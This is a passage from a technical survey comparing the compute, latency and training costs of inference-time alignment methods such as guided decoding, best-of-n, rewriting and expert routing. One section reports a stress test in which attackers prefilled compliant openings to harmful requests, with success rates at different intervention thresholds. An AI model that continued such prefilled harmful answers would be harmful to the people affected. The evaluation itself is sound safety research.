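The base model scored 5.26 without guidance. The smaller reward model cut CARDS's time per answer from 45 to 28 seconds, but it also removed most of the benefit of guidance and left ARGS worse than no guidance. Claude 3 scored CARDS with the smaller reward model at 6.26, below the 6.49 it gave the unguided model.

Controlled decoding can use a much smaller guide network that takes the base model's internal state as input instead of the text. Wang and colleagues' version for Qwen3-8B has about 67 million parameters, less than 1% of the base model. On two datasets, it raised the average reward from 2.76 to 3.09 and from 2.95 to 3.10, while ARGS reached 3.23 and 3.26. With a Llama model, it did not improve on the base model.

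### Scoring segments instead of tokens

CARDS reduces the number of reward-model calls by scoring segments. A segment ends where the base model is uncertain about the next token (its predictions have high entropy) or at a maximum length, such as 32 tokens. The idea is that uncertainty marks the start of a new unit of meaning, so the reward model scores text that stops at a sensible point. Li and colleagues recommend an entropy threshold that gives five to ten segments per answer.

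Regenerating rejected segments shifts work to the base model. For a 128-token answer, CARDS ran the 7B base model 833 times and the reward model 39 times, so the base model generated about 6.5 tokens for each one in the final answer. This is a large saving compared with 5,120 separate reward-model calls, but a batched ARGS program or GenARM reads fewer weights.

CARDS produced output no worse than that of ARGS in either team's tests. Its weakness is in serving several requests together, because their segments end at different points. Li and colleagues tried ending all segments in a batch at the same token, based on average uncertainty. With batches of four, the reward score fell from 12.17 to 9.74 and GPT-4's score from 7.66 to 7.48. They suggest more flexible batching but have not yet built it into CARDS.

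### Guiding only the uncertain tokens

Lin and Zhang's method, GGRO, intervenes where entropy is high. At each such point, it uses the gradient of the reward with respect to the tokens to pick the token most likely to raise the reward. It inserts this token and lets the base model continue to the next uncertain point. It repeats this several times for each segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

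The gradient requires a forward and a backward pass through the reward model. Because the weights are frozen, the two passes take about 4P FLOPs per token. For an 8B reward model and 350 tokens, this comes to 11 trillion FLOPs, or about 11 milliseconds at an H100's peak rate. Repeatedly rewriting segments often matters more, since every new version requires ordinary token-by-token decoding.

A higher entropy threshold means fewer interventions. Lin and Zhang measured what this does to safety on 100 harmful requests for which an attacker had already written the start of a compliant answer:

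| Entropy threshold | Inserted tokens | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.2% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 9.7% | 26% |
| 1.75 | 8.5% | 30% |
| 2.0 | 6.3% | 38% |
| 2.5 | 3.1% | 38% |

Inserting a token at about one position in ten gave almost the same protection as inserting one at every sixth position. Protection weakened quickly when tokens were inserted less often than that. With 100 requests, one percentage point is a single answer, so the first two rows are effectively equal.

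GGRO's speed depends heavily on the task. For 100 short conversational answers, it took 252 minutes, compared with 212 for ARGS and 92 for CARDS. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with much longer answers, it took 367 minutes, compared with 1,455 for ARGS and 528 for CARDS. It also had the highest accuracy on MMLU-Pro, at 54.0%, while the unguided model reached 44.1%. Lin and Zhang attribute the speed on long answers to a higher threshold. The safety results show that a developer cannot raise the threshold equally far for every purpose.

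### What the extra pass makes possible

The case for a guide is strongest when the base model is too large to retrain. Xu and colleagues did not have the resources to train a 65B model for several objectives, but they could train 7B guides and use them with it. A developer can also keep the same guide when replacing the base model with a larger one from the same family. Using a guide requires access to the base model's token probabilities and, for most of these methods, a shared vocabulary. Li and colleagues found that exchanging text between models with different vocabularies lowered the quality of ARGS.

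With a guide, the server can also change preferences without merging model weights or training another policy, and requests with different preferences can share every model. GenARM changes only the coefficients in a sum, while PARM and UniARM feed the new preference vector into the guide.

The case for using a guide model is much weaker with one fixed preference and a small base model. Training a 7B guide takes nearly as much computation as training a 7B model with DPO, since both learn from the same preference pairs and training the guide only avoids the reference model's passes. GenARM's answers were about as good as DPO's when GPT-4 compared them. After training, the DPO model runs at the base model's speed, while GenARM needs a second 7B pass for every token it generates.

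When preferences vary, the additional passes can improve the trade-offs. On a safety task with two objectives and 7B models, Lin and colleagues measured these hypervolumes:

| Method | Model passes per token | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 1 | 69.8 |
| MOD | 2 | 90.0 |
| GenARM | 3 | 99.3 |
| PARM | 2 | 113.4 |

Rewarded Soups was the only method in this test that needed a single pass, and it had the lowest score. The comparison does not include HoE, Evolutionary Soups or MAESTRO, which also steer the base model within a single pass. The results therefore support using a second pass instead of simple weight averaging, but they do not show whether the extra computation is justified compared with routed experts or a model that follows preferences in the prompt.

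## The running cost of sampling several answers or rewriting one

Best-of-n and rewriting models work on finished answers, whereas a guide model influences every token as the base model generates it. Because they need only the text of each answer, they also work with a base model that developers can reach only through a provider's interface. But the user can't read the final answer while the base model is generating, because the system has not yet chosen or rewritten an answer.

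### What n answers cost

Best-of-n processes the prompt once, generates n answers and has a reward model read each of them together with the prompt. For a prompt of p tokens, answers of L tokens, a base model with P parameters and a reward model with R parameters, this takes

FLOPs per request = 2P × (p + nL) + 2R × n × (p + L)

The table applies the formula to LLaMA-2 7B on an H100, with p = 200 and L = 300. The small reward model is GPT-2 large (0.77 billion parameters), and the large one is the same size as the base model. The waiting times assume that the GPU generates all n answers in one batch, with a separate cache for each.

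| Answers | Reward model | FLOPs | Shortest wait for a single user | GPU time on a busy server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6.7 trillion | 1.23 s | 0.02 s |
| 4 | small | 22 trillion | 1.28 s | 0.09 s |
| 4 | large | 46 trillion | 1.30 s | 0.11 s |
| 16 | small | 80 trillion | 1.49 s | 0.34 s |
| 16 | large | 175 trillion | 1.58 s | 0.44 s |
| 64 | small | 311 trillion | 2.31 s | 1.37 s |
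| 64 | large | 693 trillion | 2.70 s | 1.75 s |

Sampling 64 answers and scoring them with the large reward model takes 103 times as many FLOPs as generating a single answer, but the wait only slightly more than doubles. The large reward model uses more FLOPs than the base model because it processes the prompt again with every answer. If it cached the prompt, the two would use the same number.

On a busy server, the GPU spends more time reading caches than doing arithmetic. More than half of what it reads is the cache for the same 200-token prompt, so software that reads that cache once for all answers could remove most of those repeated reads.

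The table also assumes that all answers are the same length. If lengths are spread evenly between 100 and 500 tokens, the average is still 300, but the wait depends on the longest answer, which averages 420 tokens with four samples and 476 with 16. Sampling 16 answers therefore makes the decode phase 59% longer, even with unlimited parallel capacity. Reasoning models can produce far longer outliers. Manvi and colleagues included a baseline that discards answers after 8,000 tokens, because an answer stuck in a loop could otherwise run to the 32,000-token limit.

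When there are several objectives, the preference vector affects only the final weighted sum of rewards, so users with different preferences can share the same models. Using a separate reward model for each of m objectives multiplies the scoring work by m. With two small reward models, best-of-16 takes 92 trillion FLOPs, compared with 80 trillion with one.

### What the extra answers buy

Suppose that u is the share of the base model's answers that a given answer beats, according to the reward model. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that answer by about n × uⁿ⁻¹, so bad answers become rare very quickly as n grows. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives

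divergence from the base model ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The two sides are equal when no two answers tie. The chance that the selected answer beats a new answer from the base model is n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. Amini, Vieira and colleagues use both expressions in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024) to compare best-of-n with trained models. The values in the last column below hold if the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution.

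| Answers | Limit on divergence | Win rate against one answer | Average best reward, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 2.3 |

Sampling 16 answers instead of 4 raises the win rate by 14 points, while sampling 64 instead of 16 raises it by only 4 points, although each step roughly quadruples the computation. The reward model that selects the answer also determines the win rate, so the win rate does not show whether people would prefer that answer.

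Best-of-n can select only from what the base model generates. If one answer in a hundred is good enough, a sample of 16 contains at least one such answer 15% of the time, and a sample of 64 does so 47% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't make good answers a larger share of what the model generates, which training can do.

### When more answers make the result worse

A reward model only imperfectly measures the quality a developer wants. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ran best-of-n on GSM8K with a general reward model and several base models. As n increased, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Larger samples contain more unusual answers, including some that the reward model badly overrates, and best-of-n selects those. Huang and colleagues proved that this eventually happens in their theoretical setting, and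 proposed a more cautious selection rule whose performance doesn't decline as n grows.

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows how large the loss can be. Faria and Smith drew 1,024 answers per question from an 8B Tulu 3 model and averaged the accuracy over five benchmarks. Best-of-n reached 53.5%, while majority voting, which ignores the reward model and returns the most common answer, reached 62.3%. On MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the scores were 31.6% and 49.4%. Best-of-n thus used 1,024 reward-model passes per question and did worse than a method that needed none. With a reward model trained specifically for school mathematics, accuracy on GSM8K began to fall only after more answers were sampled, but it did eventually fall.

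Sriraman and Block (2026) assess best-of-n more favourably in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They argue that the earlier theory used the wrong measures. Huang and colleagues measured expected reward and the squared error of the reward model's scores. But best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, and developers usually train reward models on comparisons and judge the results by win rate. Under measures based on comparisons and win rate, best-of-n is optimal if n is well chosen. Sriraman and Block also point out that well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the cautious rule in the earlier experiments. Adam Block co-wrote both papers, so he is partly revising his own earlier work.

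According to both papers, a large n makes errors of this kind more likely, and Sriraman and Block propose their own variant to prevent them. A larger n therefore adds computation but may not improve the answers, so a developer has to find a good value for each reward model, using some measure of quality other than that model's scores.

### Dividing a sample budget among prompts

For some prompts, nearly all answers get similar rewards, so further samples add little. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) moves samples from these prompts to others where rewards vary more. In the main test, a batch has five prompts and an average budget of 120 answers for each. AdaBoN first generates 90 answers per prompt and estimates each prompt's reward distribution from them. It then assigns the remaining 150 answers one at a time, always to the prompt with the largest expected gain. The estimates and the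 assignment take less than 0.1 seconds on average.

Raman and colleagues compared AdaBoN with an equal split of the same 600 answers. Across 12 combinations of language and reward models, AdaBoN's total reward was higher in a median of 54% to 62% of runs, where 50% would mean no difference. They also report that it performs as well as equal splits that use 20% more samples. Their measure is somewhat generous. By a rough calculation, an equal split of 120 samples would score about 130 when compared with itself, which suggests a saving closer to 15%.

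AdaBoN needs a batch of prompts, so it suits offline work better than a chat service, where requests arrive one by one. It also generates answers in two rounds, and the second cannot start until the first finishes. When there is enough spare capacity to generate all of a single user's answers in parallel, the second round roughly doubles the minimum wait.

### Rewriting part of an answer at a time

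Faria and Smith's method, QAlign, replaces independent answers with a chain of revisions. At each step it picks a random position in the current answer, keeps the text before it and has the base model write a new ending. It accepts the new version with probability

min(1, exp((r_new − r_old) ÷ β) × L_old ÷ L_new)

where r is the reward, L the length and β sets how strongly the reward counts. The method always accepts an improvement of equal length, and sometimes a worse version, so the chain can leave a mediocre answer behind. In the long run, the chain samples from the distribution that RLHF aims for. Running it longer brings it closer to that fixed target, whereas raising n in best-of-n keeps moving the target towards higher rewards. QAlign returns the most common final answer in the chain or, for open-ended text, the version most similar to the others.

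The random position falls on average in the middle, so a new ending has half the length of an answer. A chain of T versions therefore generates

L + (T − 1) × L/2 = (T + 1) × L/2 tokens

compared with TL for independent answers. For 64 versions of a 300-token answer, that is 9,750 tokens instead of 19,200. Both models can also reuse their caches for the text before the change.

The steps have to run one after another. At the H100's lower limit of about 4 milliseconds per token, the chain takes about 40 seconds, while best-of-64 takes less than three. A busy server can still fill its batches with the chains of many users, so it benefits from the reduction in FLOPs, but each user waits just as long.

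With 1,024 versions, QAlign averaged 67.1% on the five benchmarks, ahead of best-of-n and majority voting. It also slightly exceeded the 65.6% that majority voting reached with the same model after DPO training. That training took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. At 300 tokens per answer, QAlign would use as much compute on generation alone after about 7,000 questions.

### One score for computation and waiting

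Whether best-of-n or QAlign is cheaper depends on how much a second of waiting counts against a FLOP. Manvi and colleagues combine the two in a single score:

cost = α × computation + (1 − α) × waiting time

Both quantities are measured relative to a single answer, and waiting time is the number of model passes that must run in sequence. For most comparisons they set α to 0.1, reasoning that eight answers generated in parallel often behave like two or three generated in sequence. With eight answers of equal length, the formula gives 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7. If the longest answer is 1.5 times the average length, the score rises to 2.15.

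The hardware does not determine α, the weight given to computation relative to waiting time. Counting only generated tokens, best-of-16 has a computation of 16 and a waiting time of 1, while a QAlign chain of 16 versions has 8.5 for both. QAlign therefore scores 8.5 at any α, while best-of-16 scores 2.5 at α = 0.1 and 16 at α = 1, which counts only computation. The ranking reverses at α = 0.5 for any number of answers above one. A chat service has reason to choose a low α, while a company that processes documents overnight has reason to choose a high one.

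Manvi and colleagues' sampling method, ZIP-RC, is also based on the score. They train the language model to predict, at every token, how good the answer will be and how many tokens remain, using spare entries in its output vocabulary. These predictions need no extra model pass. ZIP-RC uses them to stop answers that look poor or long and to start new ones when another attempt seems worthwhile.

With α = 0.1 and nearly equal compute, ZIP-RC raised a 1.7B model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, to 65.8%, compared with 53.1% for majority voting. A version of best-of-n with a separate reward model reached 54.7%, but it could sample only two answers because the reward model roughly doubled the FLOPs. ZIP-RC also needed one-time training on about 100,000 generated answers with correctness labels. All the tests were in mathematics, where correctness is easy to check. Predicting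 a preference score halfway through an answer may be harder.

### A second model that rewrites the answer

Aligner and MetaAligner train a separate model to turn a finished answer into a better one. MetaAligner also takes a description of the objectives as part of its prompt, so one rewriter can serve different combinations of them. Each request needs a second prefill, in which the rewriter reads the prompt and the first answer, and then a second generation:

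FLOPs per request = 2P × (p + L) + 2R × (p + 2L)

Here R is the size of the rewriter. The formula assumes both answers have the same length and leaves out the short instructions. In the running example, the rewriter reads 500 tokens and writes 300.

| Rewriter | FLOPs | Shortest wait for the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 trillion | 1.23 s |
| 1.1B | 8.5 trillion | 1.43 s |
| 7B | 17.5 trillion | 2.47 s |

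A 7B rewriter needs less than half the FLOPs of best-of-4 with a 7B reward model, but the user waits almost twice as long because the rewriter can't start until the first answer is finished. A small rewriter adds little compute or delay, but it can make a good answer less fluent or accurate because it writes the final text. Best-of-n with a small reward model avoids this risk because the large model writes every word.

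The rewriter's output can appear token by token, so the user sees the first word as soon as the original answer is complete, after about 1.2 seconds. If the original answer were 3,000 tokens long, the wait would be more than 12 seconds.

### Training the model to imitate best-of-n

If a developer always uses the same reward model and n, it can train the base model to produce in one attempt what best-of-n would have selected. Each request then takes no more computing than with the base model. The simplest approach is supervised fine-tuning on the selected answers, but Amini and colleagues found that it gave a poor trade-off between reward and divergence from the base model.

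Variational best-of-n trains the model with PPO, replacing the raw reward with the probability that best-of-n would return a given answer. Computing this probability requires u, the share of the base model's answers that the given answer beats. The method estimates u from M sampled answers per prompt before training starts. Because n appears only in a formula, imitating best-of-100 takes no more computation than imitating best-of-4.

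In a test with GPT-2, 32 samples per prompt gave competitive results and took ten minutes on one A100. Sampling before training takes substantial compute with larger models. With a 7B model and a 7B reward model, 32 samples take about 52F per prompt, where F is the compute for one pass over a prompt and an answer, and PPO with four updates takes another 28F. The total of about 80F per training prompt is roughly the compute for three best-of-16 requests, so under heavy traffic the training soon saves more compute than it used. A developer can reuse the samples when repeating the PPO run with other settings.

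*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of samples by working in rounds. Choosing the better of two answers, each already the better of two, gives the best of four. A model that has learned best-of-2 can therefore learn best-of-2 again from its own answers, and ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024. At each step, the practical version, J-BOND, draws one answer per prompt from the model in training and two from a slowly updated copy. With a reward model of equal size, a step takes about 13F per prompt, close to the 10F of PPO with one update.

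Models trained with variational best-of-n do not fully match the best-of-n sampling they imitate. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and compared the methods at many strengths of regularisation. Among the trained models, variational best-of-n supplied half of the points on the Pareto front for win rate and divergence, DPO 42% and PPO 4%, but actual best-of-n remained ahead of them all. In a summarisation test with n = 100, best-of-n again had the highest win rates and rewards, and variational best-of-n came closest to it. Variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO when sampling was less random, but their win rates were about equal when it was more random. DPO kept up with the other trained models only when sampling was less random.

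The evidence for BOND on large models comes from comparisons with other training methods. With Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at the same divergence than REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, did at any of four regularisation strengths. Google used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models. Sessa and colleagues did not compare the trained Gemma models with best-of-n itself, so these results do not show how much of best-of-n's quality the training preserved.

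*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes iterative BOND as requiring too much computation in practice and proposes a related method that needs two answers per prompt. After three rounds with Llama 3 8B, the resulting model scored 77.2% on GSM8K and 8.20 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 76.1% and 7.78 for the paper's version of J-BOND. The difference between two answers and J-BOND's three is small, so much of any further saving in computation has to come from the rest of the training procedure.

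A model trained to imitate best-of-n for one preference vector also needs another training run for each new vector, unless the developer trains it to take the preference as an input. Best-of-n itself can serve a new vector without any training, and can even rescore answers it has already generated.

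## Two published cost tables for the same methods

Two research groups have published cost tables that share five methods: Rewarded Soups, MOD, MORLHF, Rewards-in-Context and HoE. In the table by Li and colleagues, who developed HoE, Rewards-in-Context needs 14 times as many GPU-hours of new training as HoE. In the table by Kong and colleagues, who developed Evolutionary Soups, HoE needs 6.5 times as many as Rewards-in-Context. The groups largely agree on how long one training run takes but disagree about which runs to count.

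### The HoE table

The table below covers LLaMA-2 7B with three objectives. Li and colleagues give training times in wall-clock hours on four A100s, so the GPU-hours shown here are four times their figures. PAD is another method that steers the choice of each token. The last column compares each method's time to generate an answer with the time the base model takes alone.

| Method | Parameters stored | Parameters trained | New training, A100-hours | Training the experts, A100-hours | Relative time |
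|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 7.48B | 0 | 0 | 3 × 168 = 504 | 1.0 |
| MOD | 7.48B | 0 | 0 | 3 × 168 = 504 | 3.10 ± 0.3 |
| MODPO | 7.8B | 0.8B | 5 × 68 = 340 | none | 1.0 |
| MORLHF | 7.8B | 0.8B | 5 × 168 = 840 | none | 1.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 7.64B | 0.64B | 7 × 52 = 364 | none | 1.0 |
| ARGS | 14B | 0.16B | not given | not given | 2.02 ± 0.2 |
| MetaAligner | 14B | 0.16B | not given | not given | 2.04 ± 0.3 |
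| PAD | 14B | 0.16B | not given | not given | 2.98 ± 0.5 |
| HoE | 7.64B | 8M | 2 × 12.8 = 25.6 | 3 × 168 = 504 | 1.23 ± 0.2 |

Li and colleagues released the first version of the table in May 2025. The version they published at the ICLR conference in 2026 added training times, the MORLHF row and a definition of inference cost, and left the original figures unchanged.

Each storage figure is the size of the base model plus its adapters. By the adapter formula, a rank-64 adapter on every linear layer of LLaMA-2 7B has 0.16 billion parameters. With the base model rounded to 7 billion, the total is 7.48 billion for three adapters, 7.64 billion for four and 7.8 billion for five. The published figures therefore correspond to three adapters for Rewarded Soups and MOD, four for HoE, and five for MORLHF and MODPO, one for each preference vector.

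Rank 64 is well below the rank of 256 that Li and colleagues call sufficient in practice. Four rank-256 adapters would raise HoE's storage to 9.56 billion parameters.

The paper's text contradicts the table in two places. According to the text, Rewarded Soups must expand its adapters to full size to answer requests, and so needs as much storage as full models. Three full models would have 21 billion parameters, but the table lists 7.48 billion. The table's figure is closer to what the method needs, because a server can leave the adapters unmerged and get the same answers.

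The text also gives HoE's routers about 80 million parameters, ten times the 8 million in the table. A router layer needs one weight per input number for each expert it scores. That comes to 1.14 million weights per expert across the seven matrices in each of 32 layers. Two routers therefore have 6.8 million parameters if each scores three experts, or 9.1 million if each scores four, which supports the table's figure.

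### The Evolutionary Soups table

Kong and colleagues also used LLaMA-2 7B, but trained on B200 GPUs and reported costs for three tasks. Beaver has two objectives, helpfulness and safety, and Summary and Assistant have three each. Shared training means training the experts for the first four methods and supervised fine-tuning for the last two.

| Method | Shared training, B200-hours | Further training: Beaver + Summary + Assistant | Total | Inference cost | Memory |
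|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 152 | 0 | 152 | one merge, one pass | 14 GB |
| MOD | 152 | 0 | 152 | m passes | 14 + 0.19m GB |
| HoE | 152 | 10 + 30 + 100 = 140 | 292 | m passes | 14 + 0.19m GB |
| Evolutionary Soups | 152 | 30 + 120 + 200 = 350 | 502 | one selection, m passes | 14 + 0.19m GB |
| MORLHF | 15 | 110 + 315 + 504 = 929 | 944 | one pass | 14 GB |
| Rewards-in-Context | 15 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 45 | one pass | 14 GB |

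MORLHF's total hours divide evenly by the number of preference vectors, which is 11 for Beaver and 21 for each of the other tasks. One run takes 10 hours for Beaver, 15 for Summary and 24 for Assistant. The experts' totals fit the same run times. Beaver needs 5 hours of supervised fine-tuning and two runs, or 5 + 2 × 10 = 25 hours. Summary needs 5 + 3 × 15 = 50 hours, and Assistant needs 5 + 3 × 24 = 77. The exact match suggests that the researchers may have timed a typical run and multiplied by the number of runs.

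Evolutionary Soups takes the most compute to train after MORLHF, although each of its gates has only 1.05 million parameters. Its search computes no gradients, but in every generation it has to score each candidate gate by answering 1,024 prompts with the whole 7B model. The search runs for 30 generations with 20 gates on Beaver, and for 80 and 105 generations with 40 gates on the other two tasks. Scoring each full population once per generation takes 8.2 million answers across the three tasks. The method scores parents again alongside their offspring, so the true number could be about twice as high.

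The table does not show whether the 350 hours cover one search per task or all three random seeds in the experiments. If they cover all three seeds, one search per task would take about 117 hours.

### Why the training costs disagree

Comparing the two tables requires converting between GPUs. A B200 has 7.2 times the dense 16-bit arithmetic rate of an A100 and four times its memory bandwidth. If the software uses both GPUs equally well, a B200 should finish the same work four to seven times as fast. The comparison below uses Kong and colleagues' Assistant task, which has the same three objectives as one of Li and colleagues' main tests.

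| One training run | Li and colleagues, A100-hours | Converted to B200-hours | Kong and colleagues, B200-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert or MORLHF model | 168 | 23 to 42 | 24 |
| HoE router | 12.8 | 1.8 to 3.2 | 4.8, if they trained 21 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 52 | 7 to 13 | 10 |

The times per run are fairly close, so the large differences in the totals come mainly from the number of runs.

For HoE, the difference comes from the number of routers. Kong and colleagues write that training the routing by gradient descent, as HoE does, produces a separate model for each preference. Their 140 hours would then cover 53 routers, at an average of 2.6 hours each. Li and colleagues designed HoE to need far fewer routers by combining existing routers and experts to handle intermediate preferences. Their three-objective system has one router, although their cost table counts two router runs. At Kong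 and colleagues' rates, training one router for each of the three tasks would take about 7 hours in total instead of 140.

Extra routers brought little benefit in Li and colleagues' own tests. With five equally weighted objectives, the average score rose from 62.1 with one router to 62.9 with three, and did not rise further with five.

Even a single router takes hours to train, despite its small size, because PPO still has to run the full 7B model.

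For Rewards-in-Context, Li and colleagues count seven training runs, while Kong and colleagues count one per task. Li and colleagues may be counting one run for each of the seven ways to choose one, two or all three objectives. A developer who wants to steer among all three needs only one of these models, because it takes the preference from the prompt.

The remaining difference is whether the total includes training the experts, which Li and colleagues list separately. The next table applies the same rules to both papers. It includes one Rewards-in-Context run per task and, for Kong and colleagues, one HoE router per task. If the experts already exist, the table also treats the fine-tuned starting model as available.

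| Are the experts available? | Li and colleagues: HoE | Rewards-in-Context | Kong and colleagues: HoE | Rewards-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 26 A100-hours | 52 A100-hours | 7 B200-hours | 30 B200-hours |
| No | 530 A100-hours | 52 A100-hours | 159 B200-hours | 45 B200-hours |

Both papers now give the same ranking in each row. HoE needs less training than Rewards-in-Context if suitable experts exist, but several times more if they do not.

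The same recount weakens Li and colleagues' claim in the HoE paper that HoE takes significantly less compute to train than MORLHF and MODPO, even when a developer has to train the experts. With expert training included, HoE takes 530 A100-hours by their own figures, while MODPO takes 340 for five preference vectors. But at the 13 vectors they use to evaluate three objectives, MODPO would take 884 hours and MORLHF 2,184.

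The amount of work in a run also varies. Lee and colleagues, who developed MAESTRO, reported 9.27 A100-hours for a PPO run on LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 168 here. The amount of data could explain most of the difference. Li and colleagues describe training one expert on three passes through the HH-RLHF dataset. If each pass covered the whole dataset, the expert processed about 480,000 prompts, 16 times the number in Lee and colleagues' training set.

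### One pass or several

The tables agree on the inference compute for four of the five shared methods. Rewarded Soups, MORLHF and Rewards-in-Context run at about the speed of the base model, and MOD needs one pass per objective. The tables differ on HoE with three objectives, for which Li and colleagues measured 1.23 times the base model's inference time, while Kong and colleagues list three passes.

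Kong and colleagues use big-O notation, which describes how a cost grows but leaves out constant factors. They write the cost of HoE, MOD and their own method as m times the cost of generating an answer. This treats an adapter as if it were a full model. With P for the FLOPs of the base model per token and A for those of one adapter, the costs are

MOD: m × (P + A)

HoE and Evolutionary Soups: P + m × A

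With three of Kong and colleagues' adapters on LLaMA-2 7B, MOD needs 41.0 billion FLOPs per token, while a routed system needs 14.0 billion plus a small amount for the router. The memory column of the same table correctly counts the base model once, as 14 + 0.19m. Even a program that repeated the whole feed-forward block for each expert would need only about 2.3 times the base model's FLOPs, because it would still run attention once.

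Li and colleagues list HoE's inference cost as 1 in their overview of alignment methods and 1.23 in their cost table. Both can be right, because the first appears to count passes through a full model and the second measures time. The figures for ARGS are harder to reconcile. The overview lists more than m passes for m objectives, but the measured time for three objectives is only 2.02. That time and the 14 billion stored parameters are both consistent with a single reward model. With a separate 7B reward model for each objective, ARGS would need 28 billion parameters and at least four passes per token.

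The measured 1.23 also depends on software. Li and colleagues run HoE with a system based on S-LoRA, which they found two to three times as fast as ordinary adapter serving in vLLM on two A100s. The table's caption omits the serving software, batch size and text length. If the 1.23 comes from the faster system and the speedup applies to waiting time, HoE with ordinary serving would take about 2.5 to 3.7 times as long as the base model, a range that includes MOD's 3.10.

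MOD could also be faster than its time in the table, because its three experts are adapters on one base model and can share each read of the base weights. For a single user, the minimum time would then be about 7% above the base model's. MOD would still need three times the arithmetic, so sharing reads would help a busy server much less.

### Twelve objectives before the time doubles

From the measured 1.23, Li and colleagues conclude that HoE could handle at least 12 objectives before its inference time doubles. The calculation assumes that each active expert adds the same amount of time:

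added time per expert = 0.23 ÷ 3 = 0.077

experts before the time doubles = 1 ÷ 0.077 = 13

The measurement is too imprecise to support "at least 12". The paper reports a spread of ±0.2 without defining it. Within that spread, three experts could add as much as 0.43, which would double the time at about seven experts, or as little as 0.03, which would double it at 100.

A single measurement also cannot separate the time each expert adds from the fixed time that using adapters adds. If half of the 0.23 were fixed, the time would double at about 23 experts instead of 13. Li and colleagues could have tested the estimate by timing their existing five-objective system, which should take 1.38 times as long as the base model if every expert adds 0.077.

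On a busy server, the limit depends more on arithmetic, and therefore on the adapters' rank. For LLaMA-2 7B with adapters on all linear layers, the FLOPs per token double at these numbers:

| Adapter rank | FLOPs added per expert | Experts before FLOPs double |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.4% | 42 |
| 128 | 4.7% | 21 |
| 256 | 9.5% | 10 |

Twelve objectives are therefore easily feasible at the rank the storage figures imply, but not at the rank Li and colleagues recommend in practice. Their largest test had five objectives, so it is unclear whether HoE would still produce good trade-offs with twelve.

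### What a cost table has to state

Each table comes from researchers comparing their own method with its competitors. Some of Li and colleagues' choices favour HoE, such as counting seven runs for Rewards-in-Context and listing the experts separately. They also had to write their own version of PAD because its developers had not released code. Kong and colleagues' count of routers makes HoE appear to use more resources, but they also report more training for their own method than for any other except MORLHF, and their notation overstates its inference compute as much as HoE's.

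Most of the disagreements would disappear if every table included the following facts. The right-hand column shows how much a figure can change when one is missing.

| Fact to state | Example from the two tables |
|---|---|
| GPU model, and whether hours are wall-clock or GPU-hours | One expert takes 42 hours on four A100s, or 168 A100-hours |
| Hours per run and number of runs | HoE's routers take 7 or 140 B200-hours |
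| Which existing models count as free | HoE takes 26 or 530 A100-hours |
| Prompts, epochs and random seeds | Evolutionary Soups' search takes 350 B200-hours, or 117 if that covers three seeds |
| Adapter rank and the layers with adapters | HoE stores 7.64 or 9.56 billion parameters |
| Which models the storage figure includes, and whether memory includes caches | Rewarded Soups stores 7.48 or 21 billion parameters |
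| Unit of inference cost | HoE costs 1 in passes, 1.07 in FLOPs at rank 64 and 1.23 in time |
| Batch size, text lengths and serving software | HoE takes 1.23 times as long as the base model, or perhaps 2.5 to 3.7 times |
| Number of measurements and meaning of the spread | HoE's time doubles at 7 or 100 objectives |

Hours per run and the number of runs are the most useful pair of figures to report, because readers can use them to recalculate the total for their own number of objectives and preference vectors. Li and colleagues' 2026 table gives both, so readers can correct its run count for Rewards-in-Context without repeating the experiment.

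## Total cost over a model's life

Training, memory and serving can go into one total once they are all in GPU-hours on the same processor. For a method that answers n requests over t days,

total = C + H × t + c × n

where C is the one-off training cost, H is the GPU-hours per day that the method keeps reserved while idle, and c is the GPU-hours that each request takes.

Suppose that method A needs more training than method B but less computation per request, and that both reserve the same memory. Their totals are equal at

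break-even volume = (C_A − C_B) ÷ (c_B − c_A)

The base model's own work is part of both marginal costs, so it cancels out. The price of a GPU-hour also cancels if training and serving use the same kind of GPU. If the methods reserve different amounts of memory and the service receives q requests a day, it is easier to calculate the number of days:

break-even time = (C_A − C_B) ÷ [(H_B − H_A) + q × (c_B − c_A)]

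If A takes more compute to train and also more per request, the first formula gives a negative number. No break-even exists, because the gap between the totals grows with every request. Evolutionary Soups and Rewarded Soups are such a pair. On the Beaver task, Evolutionary Soups takes 55 B200-hours and Rewarded Soups takes 25, and Rewarded Soups also serves a merged model at the base model's speed.

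Only better answers can justify the extra computation in such a case. To estimate the possible improvement, Kong and colleagues chose the best mix of the same experts for each prompt, instead of using the preference weights as the mix. This raised the weighted score by up to 13.1% on Beaver and 24.7% on Summary. These gains are upper limits for a router that sets one mix per prompt, because they chose each mix using the rewards of answers the model had already written.

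### Break-even by number of preferences

MORLHF pays for every preference vector and Evolutionary Soups only once, so their training costs are equal at

v = (experts + search − shared fine-tuning) ÷ hours per MORLHF run

With the B200-hours from Kong and colleagues' cost table, this gives:

| Task | Evolutionary Soups | MORLHF | Equal at | Totals at the number of vectors tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
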